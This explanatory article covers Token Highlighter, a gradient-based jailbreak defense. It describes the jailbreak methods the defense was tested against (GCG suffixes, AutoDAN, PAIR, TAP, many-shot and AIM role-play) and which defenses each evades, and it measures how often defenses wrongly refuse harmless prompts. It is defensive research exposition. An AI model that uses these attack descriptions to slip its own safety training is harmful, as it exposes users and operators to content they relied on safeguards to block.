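# Token Highlighter, a jailbreak defense for large language models

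## Jailbreaks and defenses before Token Highlighter, 2023 to 2024

Token Highlighter is a defense for large language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. It looks for the parts of a prompt that push the model hardest toward agreeing and weakens them before the model answers. *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) introduced the method in December 2024. Xiaomeng Hu and Tsung-Yi Ho were at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and Pin-Yu Chen was at IBM Research. The conference version (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) was published on 11 April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual AI conference.

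### Tokens, gradients and refusal

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers that is all the model receives of the token. It uses the sequence of embeddings to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

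Because a reply builds up one token at a time, the probability of a whole sentence is a product of single steps. For a prompt x and a reply y, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write it in this form:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Anyone who has the model can calculate how likely it is to answer a given prompt with a given sentence, without sampling responses until that sentence appears.

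Embeddings are made of numbers, and the gradient gives the rate at which that probability changes as each number changes. Small changes to a token's embedding shift the probability a lot if the token's gradient is a long vector, and hardly at all if it is close to zero. Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internal weights, so the company running a model can do it, but a customer who only types into a chat window can't.

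A language model trained only on internet text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add one afterwards through safety training, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the training shifts the model toward the ones they prefer. A jailbreak is a way around this training. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it. In mid-2023, their attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts they tried on leading models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

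### Six attacks, and what most of them have in common

Hu and colleagues tested Token Highlighter against six attacks. They drew 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection that Zou and colleagues had released along with their own attack, and turned them into jailbreaks in six ways:

- GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds a suffix of mostly meaningless tokens that a computer search has optimized.
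- AutoDAN runs an automated search that produces fluent, natural-looking prompts.
- PAIR has a second language model write a fluent prompt and revise it.
- TAP works much as PAIR does, but follows several lines of revision at once.
- Many-shot jailbreaking puts a long run of fake dialogue, in which an assistant goes along with harmful requests, ahead of the real one.
- AIM is a fixed role-play template that someone wrote by hand.

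GCG is usually called a token-level attack, and the other five are called prompt-level attacks. A defense that detects gibberish will miss a prompt-level attack written in fluent prose.

These prompts are quite different, but when they succeed, the model very often opens by agreeing, with something like "Sure, here is", and then gives the harmful content. Zou and colleagues built GCG on this pattern. Their search only raises the probability of a first sentence that agrees and repeats the request, without aiming at any particular harmful text. They describe this opening as switching the model into a kind of "mode". Under this attack, Vicuna, an open chat model, complied with 99 of 100 harmful requests.

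Wei and colleagues offer an explanation they call competing objectives. A model learns from ordinary text before its safety training, and in that text people who have just agreed to do something rarely refuse in the next sentence. Once a response begins with agreement, a refusal is therefore unlikely, and the early training conflicts with the safety training. To test whether the wording mattered, they replaced the agreeable opening in one of their attacks with a plain greeting, and GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers.

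Jailbreaks can also work without pushing a model toward agreement. In what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization, a model may understand requests in an encoding or style that its safety training never covered, and so answer them. Their main example is encoded prompts, and none of the six attacks in the Token Highlighter paper is of that type. Models also agree to harmless requests, for example by starting a recipe with "Sure, here is". A defense that weakens whatever produces agreement will therefore affect ordinary prompts too, and how much it harms the responses has to be measured.

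### Two scores: attack success rate and win rate

Researchers usually judge a jailbreak defense by two numbers. The first, the attack success rate (ASR), is the share of jailbreak prompts that get a response judged unsafe. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the average score across prompts, where a response scores 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if it isn't. A lower ASR is better for the defender.

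The measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend heavily on how responses are judged. Early papers often searched the response for stock phrases of apology and counted everything without one as a successful attack, including confused or useless answers. Others use a second model to judge the response. In *Gradient Cuff*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) found that the jailbreaks they tested on an undefended Vicuna had an average success rate of 76.7% when judged by keyword matching, 46.4% when judged by GPT-4, and 42.5% when judged by Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly. The Token Highlighter paper uses Llama Guard 2 throughout.

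A model can reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything, so a second metric, the win rate, is needed to measure performance in ordinary use. It is based on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 harmless instructions. A judge model, here GPT-4, compares the tested model's answer to each instruction with a reference answer from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of instructions for which the judge picks the tested model's answer. A defense can lower the win rate by making the model refuse a harmless question or by garbling the question so that the answer is worse, and the metric does not distinguish between the two.

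### What earlier defenses offered

Hu and colleagues criticized the defenses of 2023 and early 2024 because some missed fluent jailbreaks, some refused too many harmless requests, and some had to run the model many times for each prompt. These criticisms are broadly fair, though a couple of the defenses look better in their original papers than Hu and colleagues suggest.

Perplexity filtering is the simplest of these defenses. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) let a prompt through only if the average of −log p over its tokens stayed under a threshold. GCG suffixes are gibberish and score very high, so the filter stopped practically all of them across five models. But it also flagged about 6% of harmless AlpacaEval questions, or about 9%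 in a version that checks the prompt in short stretches, and Jain and colleagues thought losing around one user in ten would be untenable.

Perplexity filters do very little against fluent prompts. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that AutoDAN's natural-looking text gets past them. In later tests in the Gradient Cuff paper, Vicuna with a perplexity filter refused every GCG prompt but only 1.4% of the AutoDAN prompts.

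Kumar and colleagues developed erase-and-check (called Erase Check in the Token Highlighter paper) as a defense with a guarantee. It deletes tokens from the prompt in many different ways, passes each shortened version to a safety filter, and treats the whole prompt as harmful if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to a request that the filter would recognize as harmful by itself, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request, so the filter will catch it.

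A harmless prompt has to pass every one of those checks. If a filter raises a false alarm on 1% of texts, and its errors are independent, then 110 checks will reject about two in three harmless prompts. The true figure should be lower, because the shortened versions overlap heavily and their errors will not be independent. Hu and colleagues tested the method with up to 109 shortened versions, using the protected model itself as the filter. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, rejected 98.8% of harmless prompts, and Vicuna rejected 86.2%.

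Kumar and colleagues report very different results. In their tests, the method labeled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 as the filter, when erasing only from the end of the prompt, and 98% with a small classifier they trained for the job. They wrote their own safe prompts, while Hu and colleagues used questions from real users of a public chatbot site, which may explain some of the gap. The method's reputation for rejecting nearly everything therefore comes from one setup, which Token Highlighter reused in its own comparison with fewer shortened versions of each prompt.

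SmoothLLM exploits the fragility of GCG suffixes. Robey and colleagues found that, with some kinds of random alteration, changing one character in ten reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%. Their defense makes several copies of the prompt, randomly alters a fraction of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether the prompt was a jailbreak. It needs no access to the model's weights. They also report that even one additional query can greatly improve robustness, so the extra computation depends a good deal on the number of copies used.

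However, scrambling characters also worsens responses to harmless prompts. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), the character-swapping version of SmoothLLM lowered the win rate of a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna from 86.9% to 58.7%. It stopped GCG completely but let through 46% of PAIR prompts and 56% of AutoDAN prompts.

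Their own method, Semantic Smoothing, keeps the copies and the vote, but instead of scrambling the prompt, it has the model paraphrase, translate, summarize or correct it, on the theory that rewriting will disrupt the attack while preserving the meaning. Summarizing every prompt blocked attacks well but lowered the win rate to 63.1%. A small learned selector, which picks gentle edits for ordinary prompts and heavy ones for suspicious prompts, blocked slightly more attacks and kept the win rate at 84.4%, close to the undefended model's.

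Hu and colleagues compared Token Highlighter only with the summarizing version of Semantic Smoothing. Their objection that Semantic Smoothing damages a prompt's meaning is correct for that version but much weaker for Ji and colleagues' best version. Their objection about the computation required applies to both, since every copy of the prompt needs a rewrite and then an answer.

Self Reminder, which Xie, Yi and colleagues introduced in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (2023), is by far the easiest to add. It changes only the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model, to remind the model to answer responsibly. Its success therefore depends on how well the model follows the reminder. Of the two models in the Gradient Cuff tests, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat refused 82.0% of jailbreaks with the reminder, along with 13.4% of harmless prompts,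 while Vicuna refused only 47.2% of jailbreaks.

### Gradient Cuff

The closest relative of Token Highlighter is Gradient Cuff, which the same three authors posted in March 2024. It is a detector: it decides whether to reject a prompt and otherwise leaves it alone. The starting point is that a model's replies involve some randomness, so the same jailbreak may succeed on one try and fail on the next. Hu and colleagues define the refusal loss of a prompt x as

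φ(x) = 1 − p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the model refuses x. They estimate it by sampling ten replies and counting how many contain a stock refusal phrase.

Detection then takes two steps. Gradient Cuff first rejects the prompt if the estimate is under 0.5, which means the model refuses more often than not. This catches crude attempts, but it stopped only 29.6% of jailbreaks on Vicuna. If the prompt passes, Gradient Cuff measures how steeply the refusal loss changes when the embeddings change slightly, and rejects the prompt if the length of the gradient exceeds a threshold. The change tends to be steep for harmful prompts, which fits Robey and colleagues' observation that jailbreaks often barely work and a small disturbance can bring the refusal back. The operator sets the threshold beforehand using harmless prompts, so that the share rejected stays under a chosen limit, such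 as 5%.

With that limit and both steps in place, Vicuna refused an average of 74.3% of jailbreaks and 3.4% of harmless prompts. A perplexity filter and SmoothLLM each blocked about 40% of the same jailbreaks. With the two-step defense, Vicuna still answered about half of the AutoDAN prompts, and when Hu and colleagues let PAIR revise its prompts against the defended model, the refusal rate for that attack fell from 69.4% to 35.6%.

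Gradient Cuff's larger drawback was its slower speed. It calculates the refusal loss by sampling replies and searching them for phrases. This calculation isn't smooth, so Gradient Cuff can't compute the gradient directly. It approximates the gradient by adding small random shifts to the embeddings and estimating the refusal loss again after each shift. Ten shifts with ten replies each, plus the ten replies from the first step, require 110 runs of the model per prompt. Even with many of these running in parallel, the average time per prompt on Vicuna rose from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds. Token Highlighter also uses a gradient, but takes it from the probability of one fixed sentence of agreement, so the model can compute it exactly in a single forward and backward pass.

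## How the defense finds and weakens tokens

Token Highlighter first ranks the tokens of the user's prompt by how strongly they affect the probability that the model begins its response by agreeing. It then shrinks the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens, and the model answers the altered prompt. The defense uses only the protected model and requires no extra training.

### Step one: ranking the tokens

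Hu and colleagues start from a fixed sentence of agreement, y = "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." For a prompt of n tokens with embeddings x = (x₁, …, xₙ), they define the affirmation loss as

affirmation loss = −log P(y | x)

where P(y | x) is the probability that the model begins its reply with that sentence. If the probability is one in two, the loss is about 0.7, and if it is one in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9. A low loss means the model is ready to agree.

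The sentence doesn't mention the user's request, unlike the opening that GCG targets, so an operator can use the same sentence for every prompt.

The exact wording seems to matter very little. Hu and colleagues also tried a longer sentence starting with "Sure, here is" and just the words "Here is". On Vicuna, the average ASR over the six attacks was 14.2% with the default sentence, 14.3% with the longer one and 14.5% with "Here is", while the win rate stayed between 69.4% and 71.5%. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the ASR was 1.8%, 1.8% and 2.2%, in the same order. But all three sentences were modeled on real jailbreaks and introduce an answer, so the test doesn't cover jailbreaks that obtain a harmful answer without such an opening.

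The loss is one number for the whole prompt. To find out which tokens it depends on, Hu and colleagues take the gradient with respect to each token's embedding and measure its length:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖₂, with the gradient taken with respect to xᵢ

The gradient has as many entries as the embedding, and ‖ ‖₂ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula uses log P instead of −log P, which flips the gradient's sign but doesn't change its length. One forward pass gives the loss, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all the tokens.

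The defense then sorts the tokens by influence and puts the top nα in the critical set. The highlight percentage α is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses in advance.

### Step two: shrinking the embeddings

Hu and colleagues call the second step soft removal. It multiplies each embedding in the critical set by the soft removal level β and leaves the others as they are:

x′ᵢ = β × xᵢ if token i is in the critical set, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ otherwise

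In the main experiments, α was 0.25 for both models, while β was 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. With the Vicuna settings, a prompt of 20 tokens has a critical set of 20 × 0.25 = 5 tokens. The defense multiplies every number in those five embeddings by 0.3 and leaves the other 15 embeddings unchanged. For example, (0.5, −1.0, 0.2, …) becomes (0.15, −0.3, 0.06, …), which points in the same direction but is 70% shorter.

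The model then generates its reply from x′ as usual. The defense uses the affirmation sentence only for the ranking and doesn't force the model to begin with it or to refuse. If the model refuses, it does so because its safety training now overcomes the weakened jailbreak. The defense would presumably not help a model that had never learned to refuse.

### What the influence score leaves out

The ranking uses the length of the gradient, but the second step changes the embedding only by shrinking it. Hu and colleagues don't work out how the two are related. Their formulas allow a short calculation, not included in their paper, using the standard first-order approximation, which treats log P as linear near the original prompt.

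Write g for a token's gradient and x for its embedding. Replacing x with βx changes the embedding by −(1−β)x, so the log-probability of agreement changes by roughly

Δ log P ≈ −(1−β) g·x

where g·x is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The size of g·x is never more than the length of g times the length of x. A token's influence therefore sets a ceiling on the first-order effect of shrinking it, but the effect itself can be much smaller than the ceiling, and it can go in either direction. Three made-up tokens with two-number embeddings show how far apart the two can be when β is 0.3:

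| Gradient g | Embedding x | Influence | g·x | Change in log P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.4, −0.3) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 2 | −1 | +0.70 |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |

Token Highlighter would pick the token in the top row first, although shrinking it has no first-order effect. The token in the middle row made the model less likely to agree, so shrinking it roughly doubles the probability of agreement. Only shrinking the token in the bottom row, which has the lowest influence, has the intended effect, cutting that probability by about 30%.

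This property of gradient lengths is known from research on explaining language models. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same kind of length to bound how far a model's log-probabilities can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes the length as a measure of sensitivity and contrasts it with the gradient × input score, which is the dot product g·x.

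*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) gives an example with a small sentiment classifier. All the methods it compared identified the word "questionable" as important. Gradient × input and a method that alters the text also showed that the word counted against a positive classification, but the gradient's length could not show this.

A defense could rank tokens by g·x with almost no extra computation, since the same backward pass produces g. It isn't clear that this would work better, because a linear approximation is good only for small changes, and shrinking an embedding by 70% is a large one. A large gradient at least indicates that the model's agreement is sensitive to that token in some way. Only experiments can show whether the ranking is useful in practice. One option is to shrink randomly chosen tokens instead, which Hu and colleagues also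 tried.

### Soft removal, deletion and normalization

Hu and colleagues rejected the simpler defense of deleting the critical tokens because earlier work, including their own on Gradient Cuff, had found that deleting parts of prompts blocks jailbreaks but considerably worsens answers to harmless questions. They call this deletion hard removal and treat it as equivalent to setting β to 0.

Setting a token's embedding to zero isn't quite the same as deleting the token. Deletion shortens the prompt and brings the words on either side together, while a zeroed token still occupies a place in the sequence. This matters because language models use position information. According to *LLaMA* (2023), which introduced the model family that LLaMA-2 and Vicuna belong to, these models add that information at every layer by rotating the vectors used in attention, the operation through which each token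 gathers information from the tokens before it. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) points out that the result depends on how far apart two tokens are. Deleting a token that sits between two others changes the distance between them, which zeroing its embedding does not do.

Soft removal might seem to have no effect in Llama-type models, because they normalize the input of every block, dividing each vector by the typical size of its entries. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced the technique, shows that multiplying the input by a constant leaves the output unchanged. An embedding shrunk to 30% of its length is therefore practically identical to the original after normalization.

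It can have one because each block also has a bypass, called a residual connection. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that this connection adds the block's original input, before normalization, to the block's output. The implications for soft removal are inferred from this architecture, and Hu and colleagues did not test them.

The first attention block normalizes the embeddings, so it produces the same output with or without the defense. The model then adds this output to the embedding, which the defense has made much shorter. Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 0) and the attention block contributes (0, 1) from the surrounding text. Without the defense, the sum is (1, 1), an even mixture of the token and its context. With β at 0.3, the sum is (0.3, 1), which the next normalization turns into about (0.41, 1.35), so the token's own meaning makes up a much smaller part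 of the mixture. Later blocks work with this changed vector, and from the second attention block on, it also affects other tokens. Soft removal therefore seems to dilute a token in its context, but only after the first attention block.

The same reasoning suggests that setting β = 0 differs from deleting the token, which would also remove its position. A zero vector is still zero after normalization, so the token starts out with no content. But its position still gathers information from earlier tokens in the first attention block, and later tokens can use that information in the blocks that follow.

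Normalization also affects the ranking. Because of it, the first attention block responds to an embedding's direction and hardly at all to its length. A token's influence score includes this sensitivity to direction, but shrinking the embedding doesn't change its direction, so part of the score is irrelevant to the shrinking step.

There is some direct evidence that soft removal changes the model's internal processing. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) measured the attention four newer open models paid to a harmful request inside a jailbreak prompt, as a ratio of the attention they paid to the same request on its own. This ratio dropped as the GCG search improved its suffix. On Google's Gemma2-9B-It, the median went from about 0.8 to about 0.3. When Token Highlighter was applied with β at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, attention to the request rose as β fell, and fewer attacks succeeded.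 This fits the idea that diluting the suffix restores attention to the request. It doesn't prove that the restored attention causes the refusals, since both could result from a suffix that no longer works.

### Every prompt is altered

Unlike Gradient Cuff and the perplexity filter, Token Highlighter has no threshold. It computes the affirmation loss but never uses its value to decide whether a prompt is suspicious, so with α at 0.25 it weakens a quarter of the tokens in every prompt, including harmless ones. It therefore can't reject a harmless prompt outright because of a false alarm. But it slightly degrades every harmless prompt, and the operator can reduce this effect only by choosing a milder α or β.

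The critical set is a fixed share of the prompt's tokens, which also suits some attacks better than others. In a 32-token prompt with a 12-token request and a 20-token suffix, the set has eight tokens, so at least 12 suffix tokens keep their full strength. The defense works only if weakening the eight tokens is enough to break the attack. In a long prompt with a short manipulative passage, the set has room for the whole passage but also includes harmless tokens.

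The operator needs access to the model's weights to compute gradients. The operator also needs to be able to feed the model embeddings directly, because no text corresponds to a word's embedding scaled to 30% of its original size.

Token Highlighter adds one forward and one backward pass. This is relatively little extra computation when the answer is long, because a model needs roughly one forward pass for every token it writes. The backward pass also requires extra memory for the gradients, as Hu and colleagues later acknowledged when they proposed a defense that doesn't use gradients.

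### Which tokens it picks, and whether they explain a refusal

Hu and colleagues present the highlighted tokens as a second benefit. When the protected model refuses, an operator can look at the critical set to see what made the prompt suspicious. They illustrate this with 12 prompts: three harmless questions, three plainly harmful requests, and a GCG and a TAP version of each harmful request.

In the GCG prompts, all the highlighted tokens were in the gibberish suffix. In the TAP prompts, the defense highlighted the attacker's rhetorical devices, such as giving the model a role to play, wrapping the request in a story or writing task, and telling the model to begin with a sentence of agreement. In the harmless questions and the plainly harmful requests, it highlighted a few words and punctuation marks that show a text is a question or command, such as "How", "What", "Please" and "?".

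It makes sense that such words would affect whether a model responds with "Sure", but this means a highlight is not a sign of bad intent. Token Highlighter highlights something in every prompt, so a person still has to judge whether the highlighted tokens are part of an attack.

IBM has since released the ranking step as an explanation tool, without soft removal. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025), which Hu and Chen co-wrote, describes a toolkit that averages token influence to score whole words, phrases or sentences, because single tokens often mean little to a reader. A user can also replace the affirmation sentence with any other response, including one the model actually gave.

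IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*, a demonstration notebook for the toolkit, scores each word of a GCG prompt on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba. The five highest-scoring words were all in the suffix, with scores from 5.6 to 10.2. But two words of the original request scored 4.7 and 4.6, above several words of the suffix, and the word "harm" had the lowest score, 2.0.

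The notebook's other jailbreak is a fluent role-play prompt of three sentences. The sentence containing the request scored highest, at 0.32, and the one that sets up the role scored 0.21. The top score alone would show a reader what the user was asking for, but not how the prompt was meant to get around the model's training. These scores suggest that the neat pattern in the TAP examples won't always appear, though they don't contradict those examples, because they are averages over whole sentences on a different model.

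Another problem with the claim that the highlights explain refusals is that influence measures how sensitive the model's agreement is to each token in the original prompt, while the model refuses in response to the altered prompt. The harmful request probably causes the refusal, yet none of its tokens were highlighted in the GCG examples. At best, the highlights show which tokens had made the model more likely to comply, which is useful to someone investigating an attack but doesn't explain the refusal.

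A dozen examples can't establish how often the highlights are right. The ICX360 toolkit includes a suitable test, which alters the parts of a prompt in order of their scores and measures how much the model's output changes. If the scores are accurate, altering the top-ranked parts should have the largest effect.

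## What the authors measured

Hu and colleagues tested Token Highlighter on two open chat models, Vicuna-7B-V1.5 and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Both were released in 2023, more than a year before the paper appeared. Vicuna's developers made it by training LLaMA-2 further on 70,000 conversations that users had shared online, so the results come from a single family of small, early models.

### How the tests worked

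Applying six attacks to each of the 100 AdvBench requests gave 600 jailbreak prompts per model, and Llama Guard 2 judged the responses. The win rate was based on the models' answers to all 805 AlpacaEval questions. The main results used α = 0.25, with β = 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for LLaMA-2.

For the many-shot attack, Hu and colleagues put 32 fake exchanges before the real request and added GCG text to the fake questions to make the attack stronger. A defense that disrupts GCG text therefore has an advantage against this attack too.

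The models generated text with some randomness, and every experiment used the same random seed, so there are no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. The sample sizes give a rough estimate of that variation. With 100 prompts per attack, the 95% margin of error on a single ASR can be as large as 10 percentage points. It is about 3 points for the average over six attacks and for the win rate.

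A low ASR also doesn't prove that the model refused, because Llama Guard 2 would count both a refusal and a confused answer as failed attacks. In the Gradient Cuff paper, Hu and colleagues noticed that SmoothLLM's scrambling often removed a prompt's harmful meaning, so the model gave a harmless answer. Shrinking a quarter of a prompt's embeddings could have the same effect.

### Results on Vicuna

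The table gives the ASR for each attack, the average ASR and the win rate, all in percent. "Random soft removal" shrinks randomly chosen tokens instead of the most influential ones.

| Defense | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP | Many-shot | AIM | Average ASR | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 89 | 48 | 63 | 66 | 85 | 73.0 | 77.2 |
| Token Highlighter | 14 | 1 | 27 | 38 | 0 | 5 | 14.2 | 69.8 |
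| Random soft removal | 49 | 72 | 50 | 55 | 29 | 75 | 55.0 | 74.3 |
| Erase-and-check | 23 | 74 | 5 | 18 | 59 | 71 | 41.7 | 21.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 18 | 50 | 36 | 42 | 12 | 53 | 35.2 | 48.1 |
| Semantic Smoothing | 12 | 1 | 23 | 20 | 21 | 2 | 13.2 | 30.1 |
| Gradient Cuff | 19 | 50 | 26 | 39 | 28 | 83 | 40.8 | 73.8 |
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 89 | 48 | 63 | 66 | 85 | 58.5 | 70.5 |
| Self Reminder | 27 | 78 | 16 | 18 | 30 | 87 | 42.7 | 68.4 |

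Token Highlighter cut the average attack success rate from 73.0% to 14.2%, and the win rate fell from 77.2% to 69.8%. Semantic Smoothing blocked about as many jailbreaks, but its win rate was only 30.1%. Gradient Cuff was the next best of the defenses that kept the win rate above 60%, but it let through almost three times as many jailbreaks as Token Highlighter.

That is a strong result, though the comparison left out the gentler version of Semantic Smoothing, which uses a learned selector. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested that version again, along with several of the other defenses but not Token Highlighter. They measured helpfulness by how often Vicuna followed the exact requirements in a set of 541 instructions. The rate was 38.1% with no defense, 35.4% with the learned selector, 19.8% with SmoothLLM and 19.3%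 with erase-and-check. These results support the low win rates that Hu and colleagues found for SmoothLLM and erase-and-check. They also suggest that Hu and colleagues left Token Highlighter's most serious competitor out of their comparison.

Token Highlighter's results varied widely between attacks. It blocked nearly all the AutoDAN, AIM and many-shot prompts that worked on the undefended model, but fewer than half of the PAIR and TAP prompts that did. PAIR and TAP accounted for 65 of the 85 jailbreaks that still succeeded. Self Reminder, which only adds a few sentences of instructions, did better against both, with an ASR of 16% on PAIR and 18% on TAP, but it hardly helped against AutoDAN and AIM.

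Hu and colleagues don't explain why PAIR and TAP were harder to stop. This may be because these attacks use a second model to rewrite the request itself, often as part of a story or a job. Token Highlighter still relies on the model's safety training to detect harmful requests, and the model may not refuse one that is disguised well enough. A reminder to answer responsibly could help in such cases because it makes the model more cautious about every request.

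### How much depends on α and β

Hu and colleagues also ran Token Highlighter on Vicuna with nine combinations of α and β. Each cell gives the average ASR and then the win rate, in percent.

| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 14.2 / 69.8 | 46.3 / 75.1 | 59.7 / 77.2 |
| α = 0.50 | 8.0 / 58.8 | 33.5 / 73.3 | 54.5 / 75.7 |
| α = 0.75 | 9.7 / 46.4 | 21.0 / 69.1 | 50.7 / 75.6 |

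The defense is very sensitive to β. With α at 0.25, raising β from 0.3 to 0.4 more than triples the ASR. For example, AIM's success rate rises from 5% to 85%, the same as with no defense, and AutoDAN's rises from 1% to 51%. At β = 0.5, the win rate and AutoDAN's success rate (89%) both return to their undefended levels. An operator who sets β slightly too high would lose most of the protection and might not notice, because answers to ordinary questions would improve.

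The main results use β = 0.3, the strongest setting in the grid. Hu and colleagues chose β for each model to balance ASR against win rate, and they don't describe a separate set of prompts for this. If they chose β using the same prompts they report results on, the scores are probably somewhat better than they would be on new jailbreaks. This is more of a concern because performance changes steeply between β = 0.3 and 0.4.

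Raising α usually lowers both the ASR and the win rate, since the defense weakens more tokens in both jailbreaks and harmless questions. At β = 0.3, raising α from a quarter of the tokens to half lowered the ASR by about 6 points and the win rate by 11. About half of the drop in ASR came from TAP, where the ASR fell from 38% to 20%. Raising α to three quarters lowered the win rate by another 12 points and gave no further protection.

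The grid doesn't include β = 0, which Hu and colleagues equate with deletion. The earlier deletion-based defenses that did badly on harmless questions chose what to delete in other ways. Without a run at β = 0, it's unclear how much of Token Highlighter's high win rate comes from shrinking tokens instead of removing them, and how much from leaving the other three quarters of the prompt unchanged.

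### Does the ranking help?

The authors tested whether the influence score picks useful tokens by shrinking random tokens instead. This random soft removal lowered the average ASR on Vicuna only to 55.0%, while Token Highlighter lowered it to 14.2%. It had no measurable effect on PAIR but was much more effective against GCG and the many-shot attack. The GCG result fits the earlier finding that almost any disturbance can break a GCG suffix.

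Hu and colleagues conclude that the gradient ranking is effective. They also note that random soft removal left the win rate almost unchanged, and suggest that α and β may affect the win rate more than the choice of tokens to shrink does. Their results only partly support this suggestion, because random soft removal lowered the win rate by 2.9 points while Token Highlighter lowered it by 7.4. The tokens with high influence therefore seem to matter more to ordinary answers as well.

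Comparing Token Highlighter with the random version at similar win rates is therefore fairer. With α = 0.25 and β = 0.4, Token Highlighter had a win rate of 75.1% and an ASR of 46.3%, about 9 points below the random version's ASR. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, its win rate was 73.3%, a point below the random version's, and its ASR was 33.5%, about 21 points below. The ranking still helps, but by much less than the 41-point gap in the main table. A comparison with random tokens also can't show whether the length of the gradient ranks tokens better than some other score, such as the dot product of gradient and embedding.

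### Two figures for Gradient Cuff

The paper gives two different results for its closest competitor, Gradient Cuff. According to the main text, Gradient Cuff lowered the average attack success rate on Vicuna to 24.3%. The full table in the appendix gives 40.8%, which matches the average of its entries for the six attacks. The conference version by Hu and colleagues repeats the 24.3% but leaves out the table, so its readers cannot see the conflict.

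The appendix figure is more credible because the individual results add up to it. If it's right, the main text understates Token Highlighter's advantage over Gradient Cuff. In the main text, Token Highlighter reduces the ASR by 20.7% more than Gradient Cuff (58.8 points against 48.7). With the appendix figure, Gradient Cuff's reduction is only 32.2 points, so Token Highlighter's is about 83% larger.

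If the 24.3% were right, the comparison would be much closer. Gradient Cuff had a win rate of 73.8%, and the Token Highlighter setting with the closest win rate below that, 73.3%, had an ASR of 33.5%. Gradient Cuff would then be the better choice for an operator who wanted a win rate that high.

Neither figure matches the 11.7% ASR that Hu and colleagues reported for Vicuna in their earlier Gradient Cuff paper, with Llama Guard as the judge. That test included four of the same six attacks, but used encoded text and less common languages in place of AIM and the many-shot attack. AIM was the attack Gradient Cuff stopped least often, with 83% of AIM prompts succeeding. In the Token Highlighter paper, Gradient Cuff also used 50 model queries per prompt instead of the 110 in the setup described earlier, which may have made it less accurate.

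### Adding Self Reminder

Self Reminder works through the system prompt and Token Highlighter through the embeddings, so an operator can use both. Hu and colleagues tested the combination on Vicuna. With β at 0.3, its average attack success rate was 2.3%, compared with 14.2% for Token Highlighter alone and 42.7% for Self Reminder alone. Token Highlighter had been weak against PAIR and TAP, and the combination lowered their success rates to 4% and 6%.

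Combining Token Highlighter with Self Reminder lowered the win rate to 53.6%. Hu and colleagues describe this as almost 80% of Self Reminder's win rate by itself, but an operator would more naturally compare it with the undefended model's 77.2%. That is a drop of almost 24 points, about three times the drop with Token Highlighter alone.

At the milder setting of β = 0.5, the combination had an ASR of 36.2% and a win rate of 65.3%, both worse than Token Highlighter alone at β = 0.3. Lowering the combination's β from 0.3 to 0.2 barely changed the ASR, which fell to 1.5%, but reduced the win rate to 32.8%.

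### Results on LLaMA-2

Without a defense, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat was much harder to jailbreak. Only 69 of the 600 prompts succeeded, and 50 of those were GCG prompts. The table gives the GCG result, the average over all six attacks and the win rate, in percent.

| Defense | GCG | Average ASR | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 11.5 | 76.3 |
| Token Highlighter | 1 | 1.8 | 74.7 |
| Random soft removal | 3 | 3.0 | 77.5 |
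| Erase-and-check | 17 | 5.0 | 40.7 |
| SmoothLLM | 3 | 1.7 | 51.6 |
| Semantic Smoothing | 0 | 0.3 | 32.5 |
| Gradient Cuff | 1 | 1.7 | 74.1 |
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 3.2 | 71.6 |
| Self Reminder | 0 | 0.2 | 50.1 |

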